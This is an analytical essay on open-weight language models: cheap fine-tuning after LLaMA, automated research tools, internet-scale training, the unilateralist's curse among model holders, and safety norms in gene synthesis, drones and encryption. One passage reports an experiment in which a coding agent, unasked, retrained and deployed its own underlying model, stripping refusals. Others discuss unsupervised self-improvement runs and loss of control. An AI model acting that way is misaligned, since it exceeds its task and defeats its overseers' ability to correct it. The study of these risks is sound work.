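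Vicuna followed on 30 March. Its developers, from several universities, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Training took one day on eight A100s and cost about $300. That is 192 chip-hours, compared with about 135,000 for Meta's training of the original model. The developers had GPT-4 grade both models' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) calls this evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

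In early April, the engineer Luke Sernau circulated a memo inside Google arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over this work. Fortune (2023) identified him after the memo leaked. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. Sernau claimed that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. He thought many cheap improvements to small models would soon outweigh the advantage of large ones, and that maintaining giant models was slowing Google down.

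### Quantisation

Most of this work depended on two techniques, and neither was new in 2023. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Suppose a block of a model contains the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.04, and each takes up 16 bits. To store them in 4 bits each:

1. Find the largest weight, ignoring signs. Here it is 0.70.
2. Choose a scale that turns it into 7, the largest whole number in the 4-bit range used here. The scale is 7 / 0.70 = 10.
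3. Multiply every weight by the scale and round, which gives 7, −3, 1 and 0.

To use the model, the computer divides by 10 and gets 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. The weights have changed slightly, but they take up a quarter of the space, not counting the scale. One very large weight would make the rounding much less accurate. If the block also contained 7.0, the scale would fall to 1, and the original four weights would round to 1, 0, 0 and 0. Programs therefore split a model into many small blocks and give each block its own scale.

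The smallest LLaMA model takes up about 13.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and would take up 3.4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Gerganov's 4-bit version took up about 4 gigabytes.

### Low-rank adaptation

Running a model takes much less memory than training it. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA needs more than 780 gigabytes of memory. That is about 12 bytes per parameter, because the training software must store the adjustments to each weight as well as the weight itself.

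Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. In the smallest LLaMA model, a typical layer multiplies its input *X* by a square table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA adds a second term:

*Y* = *XW* + *sXL*₁*L*₂

Here *s* is a fixed number that sets the strength of the add-on. *L*₁ has 4,096 rows and only 8 columns, and *L*₂ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a table as large as *W*, but there are far fewer numbers to train:

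- **Full table:** 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- **Add-on:** (4,096 × 8) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536

The add-on is 256 times smaller. It can only change the layer in a limited number of ways, but that is often enough to teach a model a new format or task. People can also share the add-on as a separate file, without distributing Meta's weights.

LoRA alone saves less memory than these figures suggest, since the original model still has to be in memory during training. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method cut GPT-3's trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 but its training memory by only a factor of three.

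Dettmers and colleagues combined the two techniques in May 2023. They stored the frozen model in 4 bits and trained LoRA add-ons at higher precision. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter model to below 48 gigabytes, so it could be done on one professional graphics chip. Their largest chatbot, Guanaco, took 24 hours to train and reached 99.3 per cent of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna questions. The method matched ordinary fine-tuning in their tests. But they did not trust the comparison with ChatGPT, and warned that chatbot benchmarks of the time could not measure performance accurately.

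### Style and ability

Berkeley researchers soon showed how misleading such comparisons were. Several of them had built Koala, a $100 chatbot based on LLaMA, and Sernau's memo cited Koala's results as evidence that people could barely tell open models from ChatGPT. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023), the researchers trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output and tested them in two ways.

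About 70 crowdworkers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They rated roughly 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers then measured factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a benchmark with known answers:

| Training on top of LLaMA | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
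| None | 17 | 20 |
| Wide range of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training the models to imitate its conversations made them less accurate and did not improve their coding or general knowledge. The models had learned ChatGPT's manner instead. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13 per cent of the time, and the imitation model 81 per cent. GPT-4 judged 98 per cent of the imitation model's answers authoritative in tone, up from 57 per cent. A crowdworker who didn't know the subject would easily mistake that confident tone for knowledge.

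Gudibande and colleagues think a model gets most of its ability from the first stage of training, on a large amount of text, and that a little fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present what it already knows. Starting from a larger model raised scores steadily, while adding more imitation data did not. But narrow imitation worked well, and training on the 6,000 factual questions closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA model and ChatGPT. The researchers tested only simple imitation, and noted that a stronger model could help in other ways, such as scoring a weaker model's attempts.

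The next improvement to LLaMA's base model came from Meta. In June 2023, two US senators complained in a letter to the company that it had released LLaMA with minimal protections (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023). The following month, Meta released Llama 2 openly, free for research and most commercial use. The largest version was trained on 2 trillion tokens, up from 1.4 trillion for the largest LLaMA. Meta received more than 150,000 download requests in the first week, according to Meta AI's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023).

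Even this gain was modest on some tests. The largest Llama 2 model scored 80.4 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, compared with 77.0 for the largest original model. On HellaSwag, a similar test, both scored about 84. Different teams ran the tests, so small differences mean little. Still, volunteers could make a base model cheaper and better suited to conversation in a few weeks, but making it more capable took a new training run by a company with thousands of chips.

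Sernau was right about how quickly outsiders would do the cheap part of the work. His larger forecast has held up poorly, because the best open models of 2026 are very large and come from well-funded companies.

### Adapting a model 400 times the size

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much harder starting point for a hobbyist than LLaMA was. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as the smallest LLaMA. Moonshot already publishes most of the weights in 4 bits, so users can't easily shrink the model fourfold, as LLaMA's users did in 2023. With LoRA they would train only a small add-on, but the frozen model would still need about eight B200 chips. People could rent those for a few days, but they couldn't experiment every evening on a computer they already owned, as LLaMA's users did.

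Cheap tinkering would therefore probably move to smaller models trained on the large one's output. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter derivative of R1, which came close to the original in mathematics, would take up only 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. Its success fits the Berkeley study's findings on narrow imitation, because the smaller model was built on a strong base model and mathematics is a limited field in which R1's written reasoning shows how to reach an answer.

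A small copy of a research-capable model might likewise be good at writing training code or fixing failed runs. It would probably lose more of the broad knowledge and judgement needed to choose a research question, and its confident tone could make the loss hard to notice.

### AutoResearch

In 2023, people had to think of every improvement themselves. On 7 March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released AutoResearch, a free tool that hands this work to an AI agent. The agent starts with nanochat, Karpathy's small program for training a language model. As Karpathy (2026) describes it, the agent then repeats a short cycle:

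1. Change the training code.
2. Train a model for five minutes.
3. Keep the change if the result improved, and otherwise discard it.

The user writes instructions in a text file and leaves the code to the agent. The agent can run about 100 experiments a night on one chip. By early April, more than 66,000 people had bookmarked the project and the software site GitHub hosted 9,600 copies of it, according to Verdent, a software vendor. These numbers indicate a lot of interest but don't measure how many people got useful results.

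People who published results generally found that it worked. Garry's List reports that Karpathy's agent kept 29 changes out of 276 experiments in a larger run on eight H100 chips. *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports 110 code changes in 12 hours, which made the model better at predicting text without slowing its training. A tutorial writer for freeCodeCamp was surprised that the tool "does actually work".

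This is better evidence of progress than the chatbot comparisons of 2023, because a confident style doesn't help a model predict text it has never seen. AutoResearch also improves the way a model learns, which LLaMA's users rarely attempted. But it works on models comparable to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearly 1,900 times as large as the biggest GPT-2. Some changes that help a small model trained for five minutes will not help a large one trained for several months. A person also chose how to measure success, which is the part of research where AI is still weakest.

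Having many users only partly makes up for this. If all 9,600 copies ran for eight hours on one H100 each, they would complete about 920,000 experiments, many of them duplicates, and use about 77,000 chip-hours. A lab with the equivalent of a million H100s, as Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025, can do that much computing in about five minutes.

### Training one model at many sites

Holders could also pool their chips to train a larger model together. This is usually difficult because chips in a training run normally share their results after every step, which requires the very fast connections inside a data centre. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, and anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run.

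Each participant trained a copy of the model for 30 steps before sharing anything. It then sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per value would take

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

times as much data. Each participant saved the changes it had not sent and added them to later rounds, so they were not lost. Because the organisers didn't know or trust the participants, a checking program tested whether each contribution made the model better at predicting text. It also penalised participants who seemed to be copying other people's work.

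The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly ahead of the largest Llama 2 model at 65.6. It did worse on HellaSwag, scoring 80.6 to Llama 2's 84.3, but it had trained on only about half as much text. Earlier models trained over the internet were far weaker. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, scored 32.7 on MMLU. Its organisers had approved every participant in the training.

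The method works, but the model it produced in March 2026 was about as good as one Meta had released in July 2023. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 200 times less than the 10²⁶ at which China's draft export rules would restrict a model. Participants also needed at least eight B200s, which cost about $400,000 to buy, so in practice "anyone" meant companies and serious investors.

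The same chips could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, so each of these participants could have run a copy of it. Much of that model's improvement over Kimi K3 came from reinforcement learning, in which separate sites can have a model attempt tasks with little communication between them. A few dozen such participants might therefore improve a published research model without training a new one from scratch. They would still need thousands of good tasks with reliable ways to score the answers, but a research-capable model could help them write those.

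## The unilateralist's curse among many holders of the same model

Once a research-capable model's weights are public, each holder decides alone what to try with it. Even if all of them mean well and judge the risks carefully, some will be too optimistic, and one optimist may be enough to harm everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two European rabbits sent to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

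### How one optimist decides for everyone

In the model, *n* parties can each carry out the same act. Its true value, *V*, doesn't depend on who does it, but nobody knows what *V* is. Each party's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and the party acts if its estimate is above zero. If *V* is negative, everyone should hold back. A single party gets this wrong with probability

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

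where *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no larger than *x*. All the parties hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value is three standard deviations below zero. Each party makes an error large enough to make it act with probability 0.00135, or about once in 740 decisions. The chance that someone acts is under 1 per cent with five parties and about 74 per cent with a thousand. The table gives the same calculation for better and worse acts.

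| True value, in standard deviations below zero | 1 party | 5 parties | 30 parties | 1,000 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 2% | 11% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4% | 74% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 3% |

The standard deviation measures how widely the parties' errors spread, so an act's row depends on how well people understand it as well as how harmful it is. A very harmful act belongs in the first row if people understand it badly and in the last if they understand it well. Nobody has measured this spread for decisions about automated research, so we can't use the model to estimate how likely a disaster is. But it does show how quickly a group that is safe with five members can become unsafe with a thousand, even if each member is as careful as before.

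The parties in the model aren't biased, and their average estimate would usually be close to the truth. But whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of a thousand estimates is usually much too high.

### What a single holder could do

A holder of a research-capable model can do at least three things without anyone else's agreement. They could start an unsupervised self-improvement run, in which agents change the training code, train a successor and hand the work over to it. They could also remove the model's safeguards, or improve the model and publish the result.

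A self-improvement run large enough to matter would probably need the budget of a full research programme, which perhaps a few dozen organisations could afford. Thousands of holders could remove safeguards or publish a slightly better version of the model. The last column of the table therefore applies to cheap acts, while the column for 30 parties is closer for expensive ones.

A holder might also change a model without deciding to. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), by the security company Irregular, describes an experiment in which a coding agent received a routine software-maintenance task. Without being told to train or replace anything, it retrained the open-weight model that powered both the application and future copies of the agent, then put the new version into use. Irregular also found that training started by an agent could remove a model's learned refusals.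 This happened in a controlled setting where the agent had access to the weights, training tools and a way to install the result, but many holders would give a research agent the same access. Their good judgement would then offer no protection, because they would never have considered whether to change the model.

### Dickson's argument that nobody has a plan

Andrew Dickson, who debated open models with Kokotajlo, observed in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (early 2025) that most research on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants to keep control and will take basic precautions. Some operators of an open-weight model will take no such precautions.

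Dickson had asked several researchers why this worried them less than loss of control inside the labs. Most answered that dangerous behaviour would appear first in the labs' stronger closed models, which would give the world time to stop the release of open ones. Dickson doubts each step of this:

1. A lab that saw dangerous behaviour might not report it, since even the best public commitments in early 2025 covered deployed models and left out models still in development.
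2. Researchers don't agree on what evidence would count as a serious warning.
3. Other developers might keep publishing anyway, and one strong open model creates roughly the same risk as ten.
4. Governments have not committed themselves to restricting open models that show dangerous abilities.

The third step is the unilateralist's curse among developers. If one of them publishes a model, the curse applies again among its holders, who are far more numerous. Dickson expects people to attempt every possible use of AI agents at least once, however destructive. In April 2023, an anonymous developer built ChaosGPT, an early agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". It did no serious damage, but it shows that at least one person was willing to try.

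A commenter on the post adds that people can bring out new abilities in a model long after its release. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. By February 2025, developers could cheaply train it to reason at length using a dataset of only 1,000 worked examples, which nobody could have done on release day. A developer that publishes a model after finding it just short of the threshold may therefore have released a research-capable model without knowing.

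In February 2026, Dickson returned to the subject in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* and still saw no plan. The defences Amodei proposed in an essay that winter mostly depend on the control a company gives up when it publishes weights. The only proposal Dickson knew of that would cover open models was something like worldwide surveillance, which he thought nobody could set up in time and few people would want.

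The best reply came from another commenter on the first post, who works on techniques for controlling AI. He agreed that some developers would be reckless, but thought the world would still be better off if the more powerful developers had their models under control, because those models could defend against the others. This plan is partial because, like Kokotajlo's argument, it relies on defences arriving in time, and because it doesn't reduce the number of careless holders.

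### Many holders with one adviser

The calculation above assumes that the parties' errors are independent. Holders of the same model would probably ask it for advice, and then they might all make the same mistake. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Copies of a single model should agree even more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate.

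Correlation makes it less likely that anyone acts. In the next table, the true value is still three standard deviations below zero, and the correlation is the same for every pair of holders.

| Holders | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 42% | 5% |

A thousand holders with very similar opinions behave more like a handful of separate ones. But the expected number of holders who act is the same in every column, at 1.35 for a thousand holders. With independent errors, a failure involves about two holders on average, while at a correlation of 0.77, failures are rare but involve about 25. Correlation therefore protects against acts that do all their harm the first time, such as publishing a dangerous model. It offers no protection where harm adds up, as it would if each holder's runaway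 agents attacked different computer systems.

Holders' decisions are probably correlated at less than 0.77. Part of that figure comes from events that no forecaster could have predicted, which make everyone wrong in the same direction. People also don't always do what a model recommends. Spiro looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to the human forecasters on Metaculus, the site that supplied the questions, and found none, though the sample was too small to detect a weak effect. But those forecasters are unusually skilled, and a start-up founder with a new model and a deadline might defer to the model more.

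A shared adviser can also be wrong in a consistent direction. All three models in Spiro's study overestimated how often the events would happen. If a research model were too optimistic about its own experiments, it would raise every holder's estimate, and the assumption of unbiased errors in Bostrom and colleagues' model would no longer hold.

### Too few chips to do harm

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that organisations outside the frontier labs can't use open models for recursive self-improvement, because training and research take too much computing power. In his view, the immediate task is to stop frontier development. He works for a company that serves open-weight models, which gives him an interest in the conclusion, but the cost estimates for Kimi K3.1 Pro support a good part of it. If 30 organisations could run a full research programme,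 the chance that at least one wrongly starts a dangerous run falls from 74 per cent to 4.

That 4 per cent is for one decision. If the same 30 organisations faced ten separate proposals, each equally bad, the chance that at least one organisation went ahead with at least one proposal would be about 33 per cent. A research programme continually produces new proposals, so the number of decisions may matter as much as the number of holders.

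Smaller holders could also combine their chips, as the participants in Covenant-72B did. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, points out that a milder curse remains when an act needs two willing parties. The chance that at least two holders make the mistake is still 39 per cent with a thousand holders, but less than 0.1 per cent with 30. Needing a partner is therefore a strong safeguard only when the group is small.

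### Holders with something to gain

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone cares only about the common good. A company would also consider its own profits, and most of the harm from a reckless experiment would fall on other people. If each company expects a private gain worth one standard deviation, it will act whenever it estimates the common value to be higher than one standard deviation below zero. Each company's chance of acting rises from 0.1 per cent to 2.3 per cent, and the chance that at least one of 30 acts rises from 4 per cent to 50 per cent. Among the few dozen organisations with enough chips, ordinary competition could matter far more than honest error.

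Some holders would want to do harm. If one in a thousand did, a group of 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such person, compared with 3 per cent for a group of 30. ChaosGPT's developer may have been joking, but a later developer might be serious. Advice on correcting for one's own optimism would not stop such people, and they have no reason to keep an agreement. Having more copies in circulation therefore increases two risks. Better norms could reduce mistakes by well-meaning holders, but only a lack of means or other people's defences would stop malicious ones.

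### Harm that someone can undo

The model of the curse also treats an act as a single event that happens or doesn't, but many acts open to holders would do only partial harm. The first person to strip an AI model's safeguards and share the result makes a difference, but the fiftieth adds little. A failed self-improvement run might waste a month of computing and leave a broken model. If its owner noticed in time, turning off the machines would prevent further harm.

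Bostrom and colleagues think the curse also applies to reversible acts, but in a milder form. People waste effort undoing one another's mistakes, and harm can spread before anyone notices. This distinction helps in deciding which of the three acts deserves the most caution. Publication can't be undone, while an unsupervised run can be undone until the system copies itself elsewhere or its owner stops understanding what it is doing. Since nobody knows when that point comes, treating such a run as reversible would itself be an optimistic estimate.

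Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions usually limit the curse. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch the danger. Society can then benefit from researchers' optimism without suffering from all their mistakes. He lists three situations where this fails, and names future AI as a case of all three: rare but extreme disasters, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. Unlike the chemist's drug, an improved research model that a holder publishes reaches the public without any later stage of testing.

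### Remedies among strangers

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a situation reduce their chance of acting alone until the group no longer acts too often. They describe several ways to do this, each of which requires something that anonymous holders may not have.

Holders could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. The essay on digital minds gives the example of ten organisations that each judge hard cases correctly 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten judge a case correctly is about 35 per cent. If criticism from colleagues and outsiders raised each organisation's accuracy to 97 per cent, that chance would rise to about 74 per cent. The same improvement would barely help with a thousand organisations, because about 30 of them would still get it wrong. Holders may also be unable to find one another, and sometimes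 the information they would need to discuss is what they are deciding whether to publish.

A holder can set a higher bar for acting by asking what the act would be worth if everyone else had considered it and declined. A cautious bidder at an auction likewise offers less than her estimate, because winning suggests that she has overestimated the value. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, with two parties, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. The parties don't need to communicate, but each has to know roughly how many others there are.

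For the act three standard deviations below zero, a thousand holders would be as safe as one if each acted only on an estimate more than about 1.7 standard deviations above zero. If they all wrongly believed that there were only 30 of them, they would choose a threshold of about 0.9, and the chance that someone acted would be about 4 per cent. That is much lower than the 74 per cent when they all act on any positive estimate, so even a bad guess at the number of holders helps. If a tenth of them ignored the threshold and acted on any positive estimate, the chance would be higher, at about 13 per cent, however careful the rest were.

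**Deferring to a group.** Holders can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. If a vote is impractical, each can imagine one and act only if they think the others would probably approve. Some scientific communities have managed such restraint, but their members knew one another. For published weights, it isn't clear who would vote. A vote among organisations able to start a large self-improvement run would leave out everyone who had decided against buying the chips for one, and so favour those who wanted to go ahead. A vote among everyone affected would include most of the world. National laws can bind the holders in one country, but Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse then recurs among countries, because the most optimistic government sets the limit.

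### What reasonable people would do

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* applies a 1998 result about juries to the problem. A party's choice matters only if nobody else acts. If everyone followed their own judgement, being the only one to act would mean that all the others had judged the act harmful, so a rational party would hold back. But if all of them reasoned this way and never acted, their inaction would not show what they thought of the act, and each would again have reason to trust its own judgement. In the stable outcome, each party that favours the act goes ahead only some of the time.

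Take 15 parties whose judgements are each right 75 per cent of the time, with good and harmful acts equally likely and both kinds of mistake equally costly. Applying the post's method gives these results:

| How the parties decide | Chance that a harmful act happens |
|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | 99% |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% |
| Majority vote | 2% |

In the second row, a party that favours the act goes ahead about 15 per cent of the time. Adding more parties barely changes the 43 per cent chance of a mistake, so it no longer approaches 100 per cent. But the same caution means that a good act fails to happen about 18 per cent of the time. Voting leads to far fewer errors of both kinds, so the lack of any way for holders to vote is a serious disadvantage.

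Real people seem to fall between the first two rows. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants in total, including AI researchers, elected policymakers and doctors. People usually acted alone too often, even when others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more careful when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Those conditions fit five labs under public scrutiny better than a thousand anonymous holders, so the holders might be individually less careful than the labs as well as more numerous.

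### When caution blocks good acts

Letting the most cautious party decide has the opposite fault. If every holder could veto an act whose true value was three standard deviations above zero, there would again be a 74 per cent chance that at least one of a thousand would wrongly block it. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A research-capable model would make possible many good acts that somebody might veto, such as publishing a flaw in a popular model or releasing an inexpensive method for detecting sabotage.

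*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that people who acted alone have usually done more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. People already face strong pressure to conform, and a general rule against acting alone would add to it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly favour their principle. They suggest that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset too much deference to authority.

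The critic's case is good for most of science, where other people can test a bad idea and drop it, but much weaker for the acts that worry Dickson. The critic also accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution. Several of the heroes in the critic's post faced opponents with different values, whereas the curse concerns people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. A commenter's sensible compromise is to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". For holders of a research model, that would mean studying it and publishing criticism without asking anyone, but seeking outside agreement before an unsupervised self-improvement run or the release of a stronger model.

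## How safety norms fared in technologies that spread quickly to many people

Thousands of strangers would have to follow a safety norm of seeking outside agreement before risky experiments. Gene synthesis, consumer drones, strong cryptography and the search for software flaws all reached many independent users within years, and those users followed some safety norms much better than others. Genetic engineering in the 1970s is a useful contrast because few people could do it.

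### Asilomar and the power of a funder

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. The guidelines call for each research institution to have a biosafety committee (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

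The scientists largely wrote the norm themselves, but the NIH could enforce it because it paid for most of the research. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost research grants and had to resign as head of his department. Complying also became easier, because the NIH relaxed the rules as experience showed that most experiments were safer than people had feared.

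### Gene synthesis and community biology

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. In 2002, scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The materials cost $300,000 then and would cost less than $1,000 now, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). It also counts roughly 200 suppliers worldwide.

In 2006, a Guardian reporter ordered a short fragment of the smallpox genome to a house in London. Gene synthesis companies were already worried about badly written laws. A 2004 US act set a penalty of 25 years to life in prison for making smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the vaccine. In 2009, two large companies proposed a cheap, fully automated check of orders, but critics thought it too weak and the companies withdrew it within months. That November, five companies founded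 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They made 80 per cent of all synthesised genes, the trade magazine GEN reported at the time. Under their protocol, a member checks every customer and compares every order with a database of dangerous sequences, and a human expert reviews the matches.

The consortium had 23 members when EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) came out. A company had to demonstrate its screening to join, but nobody tested it again. Members still have most of the world's DNA synthesis capacity, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), but someone could still get a dangerous sequence through a single careless supplier.

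In a 2024 test, 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA fragments from which a buyer could have assembled the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the companies belonged to the consortium, which replied that the test was misleading because the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to IFP's experience. Its researchers had a short piece of the Ebola genome shipped to a shared office, and nobody asked any questions.

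IFP attributes the poor coverage mostly to economics. A supplier pays for screening while everyone else gets the benefit, and there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. Free software can check the sequences. Checking a customer by hand costs about $14, though a recent study cut this to $1.18 using AI. In June 2026, American DNA manufacturers and the heads of several AI labs signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter asking Congress to require screening. Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to want such a law, since it would impose the same costs on their competitors.

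Partial coverage is worth surprisingly little. Suppose someone needs three orders from three suppliers chosen at random, and suppliers that screen catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders. The chance of getting all three through is

(1 − 0.9 × *c*)³

where *c* is the share of suppliers that screen. It is 55 per cent if a fifth of them screen and 2 per cent if four-fifths do. IFP aims for 80 per cent coverage on the basis of a more detailed model. Both calculations assume that the buyer can't tell who screens, which is why IFP opposes publishing lists of the suppliers that do.

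The US government issued voluntary guidance on DNA screening in 2010 and tied screening to federal research money in a 2024 framework, which it rescinded in May 2025. A stricter policy followed on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, whose screening software the government will test. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. This gives the government the kind of leverage the NIH had in 1976. But buyers will need to know which suppliers are certified, and a criminal could use the same information to avoid them.

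The policy also leaves out privately funded buyers. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports two more gaps that American experts have pointed out. Someone could order many pieces shorter than the 50-letter minimum for screening and join them, and the rules for laboratory machines that make DNA don't cover machines already in use. But the policy may affect screening outside the United States. IFP knows of a German supplier that adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to encourage others to do the same.

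Community biologists, who do experiments outside universities and companies, have had much less supervision. Their first shared laboratories opened around 2010, and European and American groups wrote codes of ethics in 2011. In a 2013 Wilson Center survey, 92 per cent of respondents worked in shared spaces, where a manager could turn people away. Nobody could enforce the codes on people who worked elsewhere. In 2017, Josiah Zayner, who sold gene-editing kits by post, injected himself in front of an audience with DNA intended to alter his muscles. He seems to have harmed nobody, but other community biologists had no way to stop him.

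### Consumer drones

Recreational drone owners in the United States have had to register since December 2015. By early 2019 there were more than 900,000 registered owners, according to the pilots' association AOPA. By the end of 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration had recorded more than 1.66 million recreational registrations, as well as over a million commercial drones since 2016. Registration is quick and costs $5.

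It is unclear how many owners comply. About 323,000 recreational owners had a valid registration in 2025, roughly a fifth of everyone who had ever registered. The rest may have stopped flying, or they may still fly with a lapsed registration. The FAA can't tell how many drones are illegal because it has only a rough estimate of how many are in use. It puts the recreational fleet at about 1.55 million, but its low and high estimates are 410,000 and 1.93 million, and the high one assumes that nobody who registered has ever stopped flying.

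The Chinese company DJI voluntarily introduced built-in flight limits on its drones in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map and would not enter restricted areas, though verified users could unlock some of those areas. DJI has 70 to 80 per cent of the world market for commercial drones, according to *100% Drone Tariff Could Force Users to Buy American* (Daleo, 2026). One company's decision could therefore restrain most pilots, including those who had never heard of the rules.

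A single company could also remove a safeguard. In January 2025, DJI replaced the no-fly zones in its American apps with warnings. DJI (2025) explained that drone regulation had matured and that operators should bear final responsibility, and it pointed to Remote ID, a signal that American drones must broadcast so that authorities can identify them. Days before the change, a small DJI drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. Drones of that weight can fly with Remote ID switched off, and Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that the FBI expected to need other methods to find the pilot. The FBI later found him, and he pleaded guilty.

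By November 2026, the American government was organising its agencies to detect and disable dangerous drones. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) notes that the authorities struggle to identify the dangerous ones because most flights are legal. New American import duties may reduce DJI's share of the market. If they do, more manufacturers will need to cooperate on any future built-in limit.

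### Cryptography after PGP

In June 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypted messages so well that governments could not read them. US law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then his supporters had printed the program's code as a book, which was legal to export, and anyone abroad could scan it back into a computer.

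Nobody knows how many people used PGP, but the export limits clearly failed to contain it. The limits did bind companies, so Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption at home and a deliberately weakened version with 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995, a French student broke one of these keys in about eight days using spare computer time at his institution. The people who followed the law ended up with worse security than those who ignored it. In 2000, the government gave up most of the limits.

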